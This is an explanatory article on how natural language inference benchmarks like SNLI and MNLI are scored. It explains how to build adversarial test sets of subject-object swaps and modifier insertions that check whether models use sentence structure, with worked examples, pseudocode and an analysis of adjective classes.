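# Rule-based adversarial test sets for natural language inference: subject-object swaps and modifier insertions

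## Natural language inference and what its benchmarks score

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one sentence implies about the truth of another. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis, assumes the premise is true, and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it must be false, or neutral if it could be either.

Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, since the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral because the premise doesn't establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. These examples come from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* by Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), which introduced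 SNLI, the first of the two datasets used to train most inference models.

According to *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), Dagan and Glickman proposed natural language inference in 2004 under the name "textual entailment", a series of public challenges ran from 2005 to 2011, and the three-label version dates from 2008. The challenge datasets held fewer than a thousand examples each, far too few to train a neural network from scratch.

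### How SNLI and MNLI came about

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read an existing photo caption, which served as the premise, without seeing the photo. The worker then wrote three new captions as hypotheses: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. Because workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, the three labels are almost equally common by design. Workers wrote each set of hypotheses about a single imagined photo, so the labels rest on the assumption that premise and hypothesis describe the same event, which *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) calls "reference determinacy".

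For about a tenth of the pairs, including everything in the test set, four more workers each chose a label. Any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of their experiments. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. The workers had no annotation manual, as Bowman (2016) pointed out in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, so the labels record what ordinary readers take a sentence to mean and might sometimes differ from a logician's.

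In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) kept the procedure but replaced the captions with more varied text. Captions describe concrete scenes in short, simple sentences and rarely involve time, belief or words such as "should". The new dataset, MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents. Its premises average 22.3 words, against 14.1 in SNLI. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so the test data have a "matched" set from those five and a "mismatched" set from the other five.

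### What accuracy on a held-out set measures

Each dataset reserves some pairs for testing, and a model's accuracy is the percentage of those pairs on which its label matches the gold label. A program that always gives the most frequent label scores 34.3% on SNLI. The table of published results on the Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* starts at 50.4%, for a 2015 classifier that used only sentence length and overlap statistics, and ends at 93.1% in 2021. An individual worker's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each worker's vote helped decide the gold label.

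The test pairs are new to the model, but they come from the same process as the training pairs. Linzen (2020) pointed out in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* that any correlation in the training half will therefore hold approximately in the test half, and a model that picks it up will score well. For example, workers who need a contradiction can simply negate the premise, but they seldom need "not" to write an entailment. A "not" in the hypothesis therefore predicts contradiction in both halves of the data. Inferring contradiction from "not" is still a mistake, since "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping".

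*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same point with a toy problem in which a network must distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or the object's position. If the test pictures share these regularities with the training pictures, all three rules score alike. Their scores differ only on pictures that break a regularity, for instance by randomising object size.

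High accuracy on SNLI is thus good evidence that a model can predict the labels of new pairs that similar workers wrote under the same instructions. Whether it does so by working out what the sentences mean is a question of construct validity, the term *Measuring what Matters* (2025) uses for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. MNLI's mismatched set only partly answers this question, because its genres are new to the model but its hypotheses come from the same kind of worker following the same kind of prompt. Workers presumably keep habits such as negating the premise whether it comes from a travel guide or a letter. One strong model of the time scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched one.

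Near-copies of the premise are also rare in both datasets. Williams and colleagues found that 1.6% of hypotheses in SNLI and 1.2% in MNLI differ from their premise by a single added, replaced or shuffled word. A model that got all these pairs wrong would lose less than two percentage points of accuracy.

### The kinds of model

Sentence encoders turn each sentence separately into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A classifier then predicts the label from the two vectors alone. InferSent (2017) is one example.

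Co-attention models match words in the premise with words in the hypothesis before predicting a label. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) introduced ESIM, which first runs a recurrent network over each sentence in both directions, so that each word's vector carries information about its neighbours, and then aligns the two sentences.

An order-blind model, or bag-of-words model, gives an output that depends only on which words occur. The simplest kind is a sentence encoder that adds up the word vectors. The best known is the Decomposable Attention Model, a co-attention model without the recurrent network, which Parikh, Täckström and colleagues introduced in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016). It equalled the best published SNLI accuracy at the time, 86.3%, without using word order.

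Researchers pretrain models such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa to fill in missing words in billions of words of text, then fine-tune them on labelled inference pairs.

Prompted large language models don't need this second stage. The researcher writes the pair and the question into a text prompt, often with a few solved examples, and takes the label from the model's response. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) presented the labels as lettered options and took the model's most probable letter as its answer. They also noticed that developers had almost stopped reporting inference scores, and among the papers announcing large language models, they found an inference score only in GPT-3's. Results for newer models mostly come from outside researchers. For example, in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) prompted five open-weight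 models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters on MNLI and two other datasets.

### Same words, different structure

A test of whether a model uses sentence structure has to take away everything else it could go by. Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, gave this idea a simple notation. They split a sentence into its words, $S$, and the structure that combines the words into a meaning, $\Pi$. Structure covers such things as who does what to whom and which adjective belongs to which noun. With $p$ for the premise, $h$ for the hypothesis and $y$ for the label, an ideal model uses all four ingredients:

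$$p(y \mid P, H) = f(S_p, S_h, \Pi_p, \Pi_h)$$

An order-blind model has only two of them:

$$p(y \mid P, H) = g(S_p, S_h)$$

Most real models fall between the two and have access to some of the structure. The split is an idealisation, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge, because words and structure are intertwined in real language, but it is good enough for designing a test.

The method is to keep $S$ the same in both sentences and let $\Pi$ differ. In a talk on the paper, Nie and colleagues used the premise "A woman is pulling a child on a sled in the snow" with the hypothesis "A child is pulling a woman on a sled in the snow." Every word occurs equally often in both, so $S_p = S_h$, but the sentences describe different scenes. Moving an adjective can also change the scene while keeping the same words, as when "A cat sits alone in dry yellow grass" becomes "A yellow cat sits alone in dry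 grass."

Now put such a pair through the order-blind model. Since $S_h = S_p$,

$$g(S_p, S_h) = g(S_p, S_p)$$

and the right-hand side is exactly what the model computes when premise and hypothesis are one sentence repeated. The model must give the sled pair the same label as the repeated sentence, with the same probabilities. A sentence entails itself, so a model that handles repetition correctly will answer "entailment" for the sled pair as well, and that is wrong. More training data cannot help. On a test that pairs each premise once with itself and once with a swapped version that it does not entail, an order-blind model gets at most one of the two right and cannot score above 50%.

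The equations of the Decomposable Attention Model show where the order drops out. Let $a_i$ be the vectors of the premise words and $b_j$ those of the hypothesis words. The model first scores every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word, using a small neural network $F$:

$$e_{ij} = F(a_i)^\top F(b_j)$$

For each premise word it then forms a weighted average of the hypothesis words, in which words with higher scores weigh more:

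$$\beta_i = \sum_j \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}\, b_j$$

The same step in the other direction yields an average $\alpha_j$ of the premise words for each hypothesis word. A second network, $G$, compares each word with its average, and the model adds up the comparisons:

$$v_1 = \sum_i G([a_i, \beta_i]), \qquad v_2 = \sum_j G([b_j, \alpha_j])$$

A final classifier picks the label from $v_1$ and $v_2$. The positions $i$ and $j$ do nothing in these formulas except index the terms of sums, and a sum is the same in any order. Shuffle the hypothesis and the output stays put. (An optional extension by Parikh and colleagues adds a term for the distance between words in the same sentence. With that term the model is no longer strictly order-blind.)

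The argument requires $S$ to count repeated words, because each occurrence adds to the sums. If "a" occurs three times in the premise, it must occur three times in the hypothesis. The swap must also leave word forms unchanged. If "chases" has to become "chase" to agree with a new subject, the two sentences no longer contain the same words, and even a model that ignores word order could use that small difference to tell them apart.

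The assumption that the model answers "entailment" for a repeated sentence can also fail, depending on the model. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) describes a few cases in which a large language model labelled two identical statements neutral, on the grounds that there was no inference to draw between them. Large language models do not ignore word order, but these cases suggest testing any model on each premise paired with itself before running it on the swaps. If it labels repeated sentences neutral, a "neutral" on a rearranged pair is not evidence that it detected the rearrangement.

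The argument does not establish in advance how ESIM, BERT or a prompted language model will perform, because these models receive the word order and could use it. This makes them worth testing, since a wrong "entailment" on the sled pair means that the model had the information and did not use it properly.

### The test sets of 2018 and 2019

Bowman and colleagues reported an error of this kind in 2015. All their models predicted that a premise about a man being bitten by a German shepherd entailed "A man bit a dog." A year later, Parikh and colleagues listed "A band playing with fans watching" and "A band watches the fans play" among the pairs that every model in their comparison got wrong. These were single examples in error analyses, but between February 2018 and February 2019 four groups built whole test sets for such errors.

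- In February 2018 Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018), released the Comparisons dataset, with sentences such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man." They wanted to know whether sentence encoders represent how words combine, beyond which words are there.
- In October 2018 Kim, Malon and Kadav, in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (2018), published passive reversals and person reversals, which exchange the two participants in a hypothesis. Their aim was to teach as well as to test: they retrained models on such pairs to find out whether the training data or the design of the model was at fault.
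- Also in 2018, Nie and colleagues built the swap set (SOSWAP), which exchanges subject and object, and the modifier set (ADDAMOD), which attaches the same adjective to different nouns. They set out to show that standard evaluation misses a model's insensitivity to structure.
- In February 2019 McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), introduced HANS, a set of template sentences for detecting specific shortcuts. The broadest of these is the word-overlap heuristic, which means answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.

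## How to build subject-object swaps

To swap the subject and object of a sentence, a program first finds them with a parser, which works out the sentence's grammatical structure. The swap itself takes a line of code. Most of the work goes into checks, because swapping two phrases can introduce many kinds of small errors into an English sentence. Nie and colleagues, who built the swap set, remarked that producing natural and grammatical data from a single rule "already takes tons of time and resources".

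### The procedure

These steps combine what the builders of the sets from 2018 to 2020 did. None of them published exactly this list.

1. Parse the sentence.
2. Find the main verb, its subject and its direct object. If any of the three is missing, go on to the next sentence. The SNLI caption "A soccer game with multiple males playing", for instance, has no main verb and offers nothing to swap.
3. Exchange the two noun phrases whole, so that articles, adjectives and other modifiers travel with their noun. Everything else stays in place.
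4. Repair the capital letter at the start and make the verb agree with its new subject.
5. Filter. Drop sentences whose subject or object is a pronoun, verbs such as "meet" for which the swapped sentence may mean the same as the original, and pairs whose two sentences no longer contain the same words.

In pseudocode, where a verb's lemma is its dictionary form ("pull" for "is pulling"):

```
SKIP_VERBS = {be, have, meet, kiss, marry, ...}

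make_swap(sentence):
    tree = parse(sentence)
    verb = main_verb(tree)
    subj = noun_phrase(tree, verb, "subject")
    obj  = noun_phrase(tree, verb, "object")
    if verb, subj or obj is missing: return nothing

    new = exchange(sentence, subj, obj)
    new = fix_capitals(fix_agreement(new, verb))

    if subj or obj is a pronoun: return nothing
    if lemma(verb) in SKIP_VERBS: return nothing
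    if word_counts(new) != word_counts(sentence): return nothing
    return (premise = sentence, hypothesis = new)
```

The word count check should ignore capitalization. It discards every pair whose verb had to change form, which is right for a test set. A changed verb form hardly matters in training data, so a builder can delete the check and keep the repaired sentences.

In SNLI, each caption serves as the premise of about three pairs, so a program that loops over the pairs will make most swaps three times. It should loop over the distinct captions instead.

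### One caption by hand

Take the sled caption from the talk by Nie and colleagues: "A woman is pulling a child on a sled in the snow." A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. Here indentation shows the links:

```
pulling            main verb
    woman          subject of "pulling"
        A          article of "woman"
    is             auxiliary of "pulling"
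    child          object of "pulling"
        a          article of "child"
    on a sled      modifier of "pulling"
    in the snow    modifier of "pulling"
```

The subject phrase is "woman" with everything below it, and the object phrase is "child" with everything below it. Exchanging them gives "a child is pulling A woman on a sled in the snow", and fixing the capitals gives a proper sentence. Both nouns are singular, so "is" can stay. Neither phrase is a pronoun, "pull" is not on the list of verbs to skip, and every word occurs as often as before. The finished pair is:

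- Premise: A woman is pulling a child on a sled in the snow.
- Hypothesis: A child is pulling a woman on a sled in the snow.

Nie and colleagues showed this pair, but it depends on where the parser attaches "on a sled". The phrase could just as well modify "child", which is arguably the more natural reading, since the child is the one on the sled. The object phrase then becomes "a child on a sled", and the same program returns "A child on a sled is pulling a woman in the snow." This sentence also has the right words and describes a new scene, though an odder one, in which the child sits on the sled and pulls. Either sentence would work for a test, but attaching such phrases is among the harder decisions for a parser, so a builder cannot predict which sentence the program will return and has to check.

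### Four ways of making the pairs

Nie and colleagues used much the same method. They ran the Stanford Parser from CoreNLP 3.8.0 on premises from SNLI's development set and obtained 971 pairs. That set has roughly 3,300 distinct captions, so if they used each caption once, a little under a third yielded a pair. They also made swaps from SNLI's training captions and, in a retraining experiment, added 20,000 perturbed examples per epoch (one pass through the training data).

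Real captions supply a wide range of nouns, verbs and sentence structures without anyone having to invent them. But swapping makes them less natural, because people in captions mostly act on things, and things make poor subjects. The slides reproduce an early draft of the paper in which the example swap turns "People are throwing tomatoes at each other" into "Tomatoes are throwing people at each other." A model might reject that sentence just because it is absurd, a problem discussed in the section on clues. The pairs are also poorly controlled, because length, vocabulary and construction all vary between them, so a wrong answer may have more than one cause.

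In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) used MNLI, mainly to make training data. MNLI comes with constituency parses, which bracket a sentence into nested phrases, so they did not need to run a parser. They searched the parses for main clauses whose verb phrase directly contains exactly one noun phrase. This rule excludes sentences such as "The man gave the boy a ball", where a program would have to choose between two objects. They also excluded clauses whose subject or object was a personal pronoun or whose verb was "be" or "have", and they left out the telephone conversations as too noisy.

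Anyone reusing this search on captions should watch for auxiliaries. In the usual bracketing, "is pulling a child" is a verb phrase inside another verb phrase:

```
(S (NP A woman)
   (VP is
       (VP pulling (NP a child) ...)))
```

The outer verb phrase contains no noun phrase directly, so the rule, taken literally, skips the sled caption and most captions about what someone "is doing". The search has to step down through the auxiliaries first.

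Min and colleagues built their pairs in two ways. Write $p$ for the premise of an MNLI pair, $h$ for its hypothesis and $\mathrm{INV}(h)$ for the hypothesis with subject and object exchanged:

$$\text{original premise: } (p, h) \rightarrow (p, \mathrm{INV}(h))$$

$$\text{transformed hypothesis: } (p, h) \rightarrow (h, \mathrm{INV}(h))$$

One source pair has the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" and the hypothesis "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos." Swapping the hypothesis's subject and object gives "16 El Grecos contain this small collection." The original-premise variant pairs this inverted hypothesis with the original premise. The transformed-hypothesis variant replaces that premise with the original hypothesis.

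The second variant has the same design as the swap set, with the same words in the premise and hypothesis apart from "contains" and "contain". It works whatever the label of the source pair, because it doesn't use the source premise. Min and colleagues point out that it doesn't need an inference dataset, so any large collection of sentences will do.

The original-premise variant works only where $h$ follows from $p$, because otherwise the relation between $p$ and the inverted sentence is unknown. The premise and hypothesis also use different words, so the simple argument about a repeated sentence no longer applies. Instead, a builder can compare the model's answers to $(p, h)$ and $(p, \mathrm{INV}(h))$. An order-blind model must give nearly the same answer to both, even though only the first is an entailment.

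Suitable sources were scarce, so the original-premise variant yielded only 1,215 examples from the roughly 393,000 pairs in MNLI's training set, or about one for every hundred entailment pairs. Min and colleagues then limited every other kind of set to that size for a fair comparison, and randomly drew smaller sets of 405 and 101 examples. Their published code, *syntactic-augmentation-nli*, runs on Python 2 and writes the two variants to separate files, "inv_orig" and "inv_trsf".

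MNLI's genres make these sentences more varied than captions, but they are often no more natural once inverted. For example, "The carriage made a lot of noise" became "A lot of noise made the carriage." Min and colleagues did not try to prevent this, which seems reasonable for training data but would be a poor choice for a test set.

Kim and colleagues identified the participants using semantic role labels, which mark who performs the action (ARG0) and who or what undergoes it (ARG1). They labeled SNLI hypotheses with the program SENNA, then used spaCy to find the number of the nouns and the tense of the verb so that they could put the verb in its correct form. They changed only the main verb of each sentence.

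Their program first turns "A woman is using a large umbrella" into an ordinary passive, "A large umbrella is being used by a woman," which means the same and keeps the original label. If that label is entailment, the program also makes a passive reversal, "A woman is being used by a large umbrella." The two new hypotheses have the same words and the same premise but need different labels, so a model that gives both the same label gets one wrong. The ordinary passive thus serves as a control for the reversal, and the swap set has no such controls. The program could make a passive from the hypothesis in 2,325 of SNLI's 9,824 test pairs, about a quarter, and also a reversal in 722 of those.

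Kim and colleagues saw that passive reversals are at least as absurd as plain swaps. They swapped people's names instead, because one person can usually do what another can. Captions rarely name anyone, so the team used FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. The claim "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name." The names have no articles to move with them, the verb still agrees, and the result reads as well as the original.

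This method yields few pairs because a claim must follow from its evidence and have one person's name in the ARG0 phrase and another's in the ARG1 phrase of its main verb. More than 600,000 training pairs gave 3,154 reversals, and the test set has only 69. With 69 pairs, each answer changes the score by about 1.4 percentage points. A score near 50% has a standard error of about six points, so small differences between models on this set are not good evidence that one is better.

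HANS does without parsing, because McCoy and colleagues wrote the structure themselves:

$$\text{The } N_1\ V \text{ the } N_2 \;\rightarrow\; \text{The } N_2\ V \text{ the } N_1$$

A program fills the slots from word lists until it has 1,000 pairs, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". The printed examples are all in the past tense, where a verb like "mentioned" has the same form for every subject, and every noun phrase starts with "the". The two sentences therefore contain exactly the same words without any corrections. The word lists also let McCoy and colleagues keep every swap plausible. They used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the templates need, so that a model could not fail just because it had never seen a verb used that way.

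Four further HANS templates pair a longer premise with a hypothesis that reverses the roles and drops some of the premise's words. For example, "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" is paired with "The doctors saw the manager", and "The senators were recommended by the managers" with "The senators recommended the managers." Each template has 1,000 pairs. A builder can use them to test whether a model that handles the plain swap also handles it when the premise contains extra words.

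Filling one sentence pattern with different nouns and verbs gives the most control of any method but the least variety. A model that fails on ten of the thousand swaps will probably fail on the rest, so the set is much weaker evidence about how the model handles English than a thousand independent sentences would be.

| Set | Source of the sentences | How the program finds the participants | Pairs |
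|---|---|---|---|
| Swap set, Nie and colleagues | SNLI premises | Dependency parse | 971 for testing |
| Inversions, Min and colleagues | MNLI hypotheses | Constituency parse | 101, 405 or 1,215 for training |
| Passive reversals, Kim and colleagues | SNLI hypotheses | Semantic roles | 39,482 training, 724 validation, 722 test |
| Person reversals, Kim and colleagues | FEVER claims | Semantic roles and names | 3,154 training, 95 validation, 69 test |
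| HANS swaps, McCoy and colleagues | One template | Known in advance | 1,000 for testing |

A sensible approach for a new test set is to build a template set and a parsed set and report results on each separately. If a model fails on the template set, word order is almost certainly the reason. The parsed set then gives some idea of whether the failure carries over to sentences people actually write.

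### Where swaps go wrong

Parser errors cause some bad swaps. "A dog chases a boy and a girl watches" has two clauses, but a parser may read "a boy and a girl" as one phrase and label it the object of "chases." The program will then return "A boy and a girl chase a dog watches." If pairs like this stay in the set, part of the score measures how the model handles ungrammatical sentences. Long sentences with several verbs cause most of these errors, and limiting sentence length is a crude but easy way to reduce them.

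If a program moves a noun but leaves its modifying phrase behind, the error is harder to notice because the result is grammatical. For example, swapping only the articles and nouns in "A girl in a pink top spins a ribbon" gives "A ribbon in a pink top spins a girl." This changes both who spins whom and who wears the pink top, so the pair mixes a swap with a modifier test. Swapping the whole phrases gives "A ribbon spins a girl in a pink top," which is still silly but differs from the premise only in the intended way.

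Pronouns change form with their role. "She is feeding him" turns into "Him is feeding she", and correcting the case gives "He is feeding her", which shares neither pronoun with the original. It is simpler to drop such sentences, as Min and colleagues did. But their filter doesn't cover pronouns inside a longer phrase, so "A man is walking his dog" passes and becomes "His dog is walking a man", where "his" now seems to refer to somebody else. "Each other" causes the same problem in the tomato sentence, since after the swap the tomatoes throw people at one another. A stricter filter would reject any sentence containing "his", "her", "their", "himself" or "each other".

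A swapped sentence can have correct subject-verb agreement and still not be correct English. Min and colleagues give the example of "the movie stars Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise", which their program turned into "Matt Dillon and Gary Sinise star the movie." The program correctly changed "stars" to "star", but actors star *in* a movie, and agreement rules don't add the missing preposition.

Reciprocal verbs are the most damaging case, because the swapped sentence is grammatical but its label is wrong. If the buyer met the seller, the seller most likely met the buyer. Kim and colleagues filtered out verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", and any verb that appears with the preposition "with". Min and colleagues mention the problem with "meet" and accepted some noise in their labels. No list of verbs can be complete, because some verbs are reciprocal only in certain uses. For example, swapping the subject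 and object of "play" preserves the meaning of "The red team is playing the blue team" but not of "The girl is playing the violin". The section on gold labels covers how to label the remaining swaps.

### Grammars, prompts and human readers

*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo and colleagues, 2020) generates the new sentence from scratch to avoid broken sentences. It uses the English Resource Grammar, a set of hand-written rules that took more than twenty years to develop. The grammar turns a sentence into a formal description of its meaning, a transformation rule edits that description, and the grammar then produces every sentence that expresses the result, with word forms and agreement handled automatically. GPT-2, an early language model, picks the most probable one. The method also handles sentences that the simpler procedure would skip because they have no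 direct object. For example, it swaps the subject with the object of a preposition to turn "The people look at the mountain" into "The mountain looks at the people."

As that example shows, a grammar guarantees that sentences are grammatical, but not that they make sense. Another output is "It is a board game that is playing a woman." The method also has limited coverage. Across all seven of its transformations, it could transform both sentences in only 19.7% of SNLI pairs and 21.0% of MNLI pairs, and the pairs it misses are probably the more complicated ones. Li and colleagues list the subject-object swap among the seven, but their experiments used other transformations, so LIT has no swap set to compare with the 971 pairs.

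Language models can now do the whole swap from a prompt, as in recent work on models that combine images and text. In *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025), the model is prompted to find two noun phrases that can trade places, answer whether a good swap is possible, and then write it. The new sentence must be fluent, make sense and describe a different scene. The option to answer "No" is an advantage over a parser rule, which will swap "people" and "tomatoes" even if the result makes no sense. But the prompt's example turns "A cat resting on a laptop next to a person" into "A cat resting on a person next to a laptop". The cat is the subject of both sentences, so subject-object swaps would need a narrower instruction.

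The prompt in *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026) supplies only a verb and asks a model for ten pairs of scenes, one normal and one "logical but extremely uncommon", which differ only in the positions of subject and object. The model can choose participants that suit both roles, whereas a parser rule has to use those in the caption. However, the sentences are no longer written by people, and the model may change more than the order. The word count from the pseudocode catches any rewording and takes little compute. It is also better not to test a model on swaps that it wrote.

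All of these methods still need people to check the swapped sentences. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) describes a simple way to do this for sentences from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. A program exchanged the two candidates in each sentence, which sometimes produced nonsense, such as a man who broke both his crutches and is walking with ankles. Three native speakers who did not know the test then marked each sentence as switchable or not, and only the 131 sentences on which all three agreed went into the set. The same check is practical for a larger set. The crowd workers whose answers McCoy and colleagues kept spent about nine seconds on each HANS pair, and at that pace three readings of all 971 swaps would take a little over seven hours.

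## How to build modifier insertions

A modifier pair needs two nouns and an adjective that could describe either one. It doesn't need a verb with a subject and an object, which means many captions that can't be used for swaps still work, such as "A soccer game with multiple males playing". Nie and colleagues built 1,783 modifier pairs from SNLI's development captions, nearly twice their number of swaps.

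### The procedure

Steps 2 to 4 follow their description. They don't spell out step 1, but step 3 needs something like it. The checks in step 5 are extra precautions.

1. Parse the sentences of SNLI and record each adjective together with the noun it modifies. This gives a table of the adjectives that SNLI uses with "cat", with "grass" and so on.
2. Take a caption with at least two different nouns.
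3. Pick an adjective that the table lists for both nouns.
4. Insert the adjective before one noun to make the premise, and before the other noun to make the hypothesis.
5. Drop the pair if the two sentences don't contain the same words, or if one of the nouns already has a conflicting adjective (a "black white dog").

The original caption appears in neither sentence. Step 3 keeps the pairs sensible, since SNLI presumably contains "wooden table" and "wooden bench" but not "wooden toddler". A language model can also find adjectives by filling the slot before the noun, as *NatLogAttack* (2023) does with a small model, DistilBERT. This method needs no lookup table, but it checks only one noun at a time.

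The word count in step 5 detects an easily missed change from "a" to "an". "A yellow cat sits in dry grass" and "A cat sits in dry yellow grass" contain the same words. If "orange" replaces "yellow" in both, the first sentence begins with "An" and the second still begins with "A", so the words no longer match.

Insertion can also put adjectives in the wrong order. An early draft reproduced in Nie and colleagues' slides has the premise "A young small woman is singing into a microphone." English speakers normally put size before age, so "a small young woman" would be better. The program apparently inserts the adjective directly before the noun, and the simplest remedy is to modify only nouns that don't already have an adjective.

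### One pair in logic

The slides' main example uses the cat. Leaving out "alone", the premise "A yellow cat sits alone in dry grass" becomes

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,[\mathrm{cat}(x) \wedge \mathrm{yellow}(x) \wedge \mathrm{grass}(y) \wedge \mathrm{dry}(y) \wedge \mathrm{sitsIn}(x,y)]$$

and the hypothesis "A cat sits alone in dry yellow grass" becomes

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,[\mathrm{cat}(x) \wedge \mathrm{grass}(y) \wedge \mathrm{dry}(y) \wedge \mathrm{yellow}(y) \wedge \mathrm{sitsIn}(x,y)]$$

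The formulas differ only in that "yellow" applies to $x$ in the premise and to $y$ in the hypothesis. Three scenes are enough to determine the label.

| Scene | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow cat in dry brown grass | true | false |
| A black cat in dry yellow grass | false | true |
| A yellow cat in dry yellow grass | true | true |

The pair is neutral because the yellow cat in brown grass rules out entailment and the yellow cat in yellow grass rules out contradiction. The black cat shows that the hypothesis doesn't imply the premise either, so as far as logic goes, a builder can use the pair in either direction.

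### Deleting, adding and moving

Moving an adjective means deleting it in one place and adding it in another. Either step can be a test by itself, and several datasets use one or the other.

| Operation | Premise | Hypothesis | Usual label | Words in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | A yellow cat sits in dry grass | A cat sits in dry grass | entailment | one fewer |
| Add | A cat sits in dry grass | A yellow cat sits in dry grass | neutral | one more |
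| Move | A yellow cat sits in dry grass | A cat sits in dry yellow grass | neutral | the same |

Deleting a modifier does not expose the word-overlap heuristic, because the correct label is "entailment", which the heuristic also predicts. Adding a modifier requires a different label, but the hypothesis then contains a word that the premise lacks, and a model that ignores word order can detect that.

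A model can score well on inserted adjectives using only the new word, as shown by the Add-One task from Pavlick and Callison-Burch's *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (2016). Premise and hypothesis differ by one inserted adjective, and the system labels each pair as entailment or non-entailment. A rule that gives the adjective's most common label in the training data, ignoring the rest of the sentence, scored 92%, compared with 93% for human annotators. The best system in the original comparison, a recurrent network, scored 87%, and always answering "non-entailment" scored 85%. In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021), Apidianaki and Garí Soler got a fine-tuned BERT to 91%, still slightly below the lookup rule. A good score on added adjectives is therefore poor evidence that a model identifies which noun the adjective belongs to.

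Only the move keeps the vocabulary fixed, so that an order-blind model must treat the pair as a repeated sentence.

### Which adjectives are safe

The cat formulas treat "yellow" as a property that a thing has or lacks, whatever else it is. This works for only some adjectives. Linguists classify adjectives by how the things that the adjective and noun describe together ($AN$) relate to those that the noun describes alone ($N$). The definitions predict the labels below.

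| Class | Example | Definition | Delete | Add | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red car | $AN = A \cap N$ | entailment | neutral | neutral |
| Subsective but not intersective | skilful surgeon | $AN \subset N$ | entailment | neutral | neutral |
| Privative | fake gun | $AN \cap N = \emptyset$ | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| Modal | alleged thief | $AN$ may or may not fall within $N$ | neutral | neutral | neutral |

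Intersective adjectives such as colours are the safest. A red car is a car and is red, so it is also a red vehicle.

A skilful surgeon who also plays the violin need not be a skilful violinist. "Skilful" here means skilful *as a surgeon*, and a formula with a free-standing $\mathrm{skilful}(x)$ would wrongly imply that she is skilful at both. Size words behave the same way. A small elephant is not a small animal, and *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) uses this contrast to test language models. "Small" and "skilful" are still usable in modifier pairs, because a small elephant is an elephant and a skilful surgeon is a surgeon, so the label is unaffected.

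Privative adjectives such as "fake" change the label from neutral to contradiction. Moving the adjective in "A man with a fake beard is holding a gun" gives "A man with a beard is holding a fake gun." If both sentences describe the same man, and a fake gun isn't a gun, they can't both be true. A program that labels every modifier pair neutral will mislabel this one.

With modal adjectives the label stays neutral, but for a different reason. "An alleged thief is talking to a witness" doesn't establish that there is a thief, so it doesn't entail "A thief is talking to an alleged witness", regardless of how the witness is described. HANS has a parallel case with adverbs, where McCoy and colleagues label deleting "certainly" an entailment and deleting "probably" a non-entailment.

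Readers don't follow these definitions very closely, as Pavlick and Callison-Burch found in *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives* (2016), which tested 60 adjectives that linguists class as privative or modal. For each adjective, they took ten newspaper sentences, deleted the adjective, and paired each original with its shortened version in both directions. Five crowd workers judged each pair. In a control sample of 100 random adjective-noun combinations, presumably nearly all subsective, workers judged 96% of deletions to be entailments and 73% of additions to be neutral, roughly as expected.

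The modal adjectives behaved almost like ordinary ones. Workers judged that deleting one produced an entailment in 80% of cases, although the definition predicts neutral. Often the doubt the adjective expresses doesn't matter to the rest of the sentence. For example, an investigation into someone's "alleged role" is, for most purposes, an investigation into their role.

Adding a privative adjective such as "fake" often produced the predicted contradiction, but deleting one often produced an entailment. Readers who see "ID" assume that it isn't fake, yet they accept that a fake ID is an ID. Pavlick and Callison-Burch suggest that the contradiction comes from a conversational convention that a speaker who knows an ID is fake should say so. Some linguists go further and hold that no adjectives are truly privative, because "gun" can cover both real and fake guns. Otherwise the question "Is that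 gun real or fake?" would be hard to make sense of.

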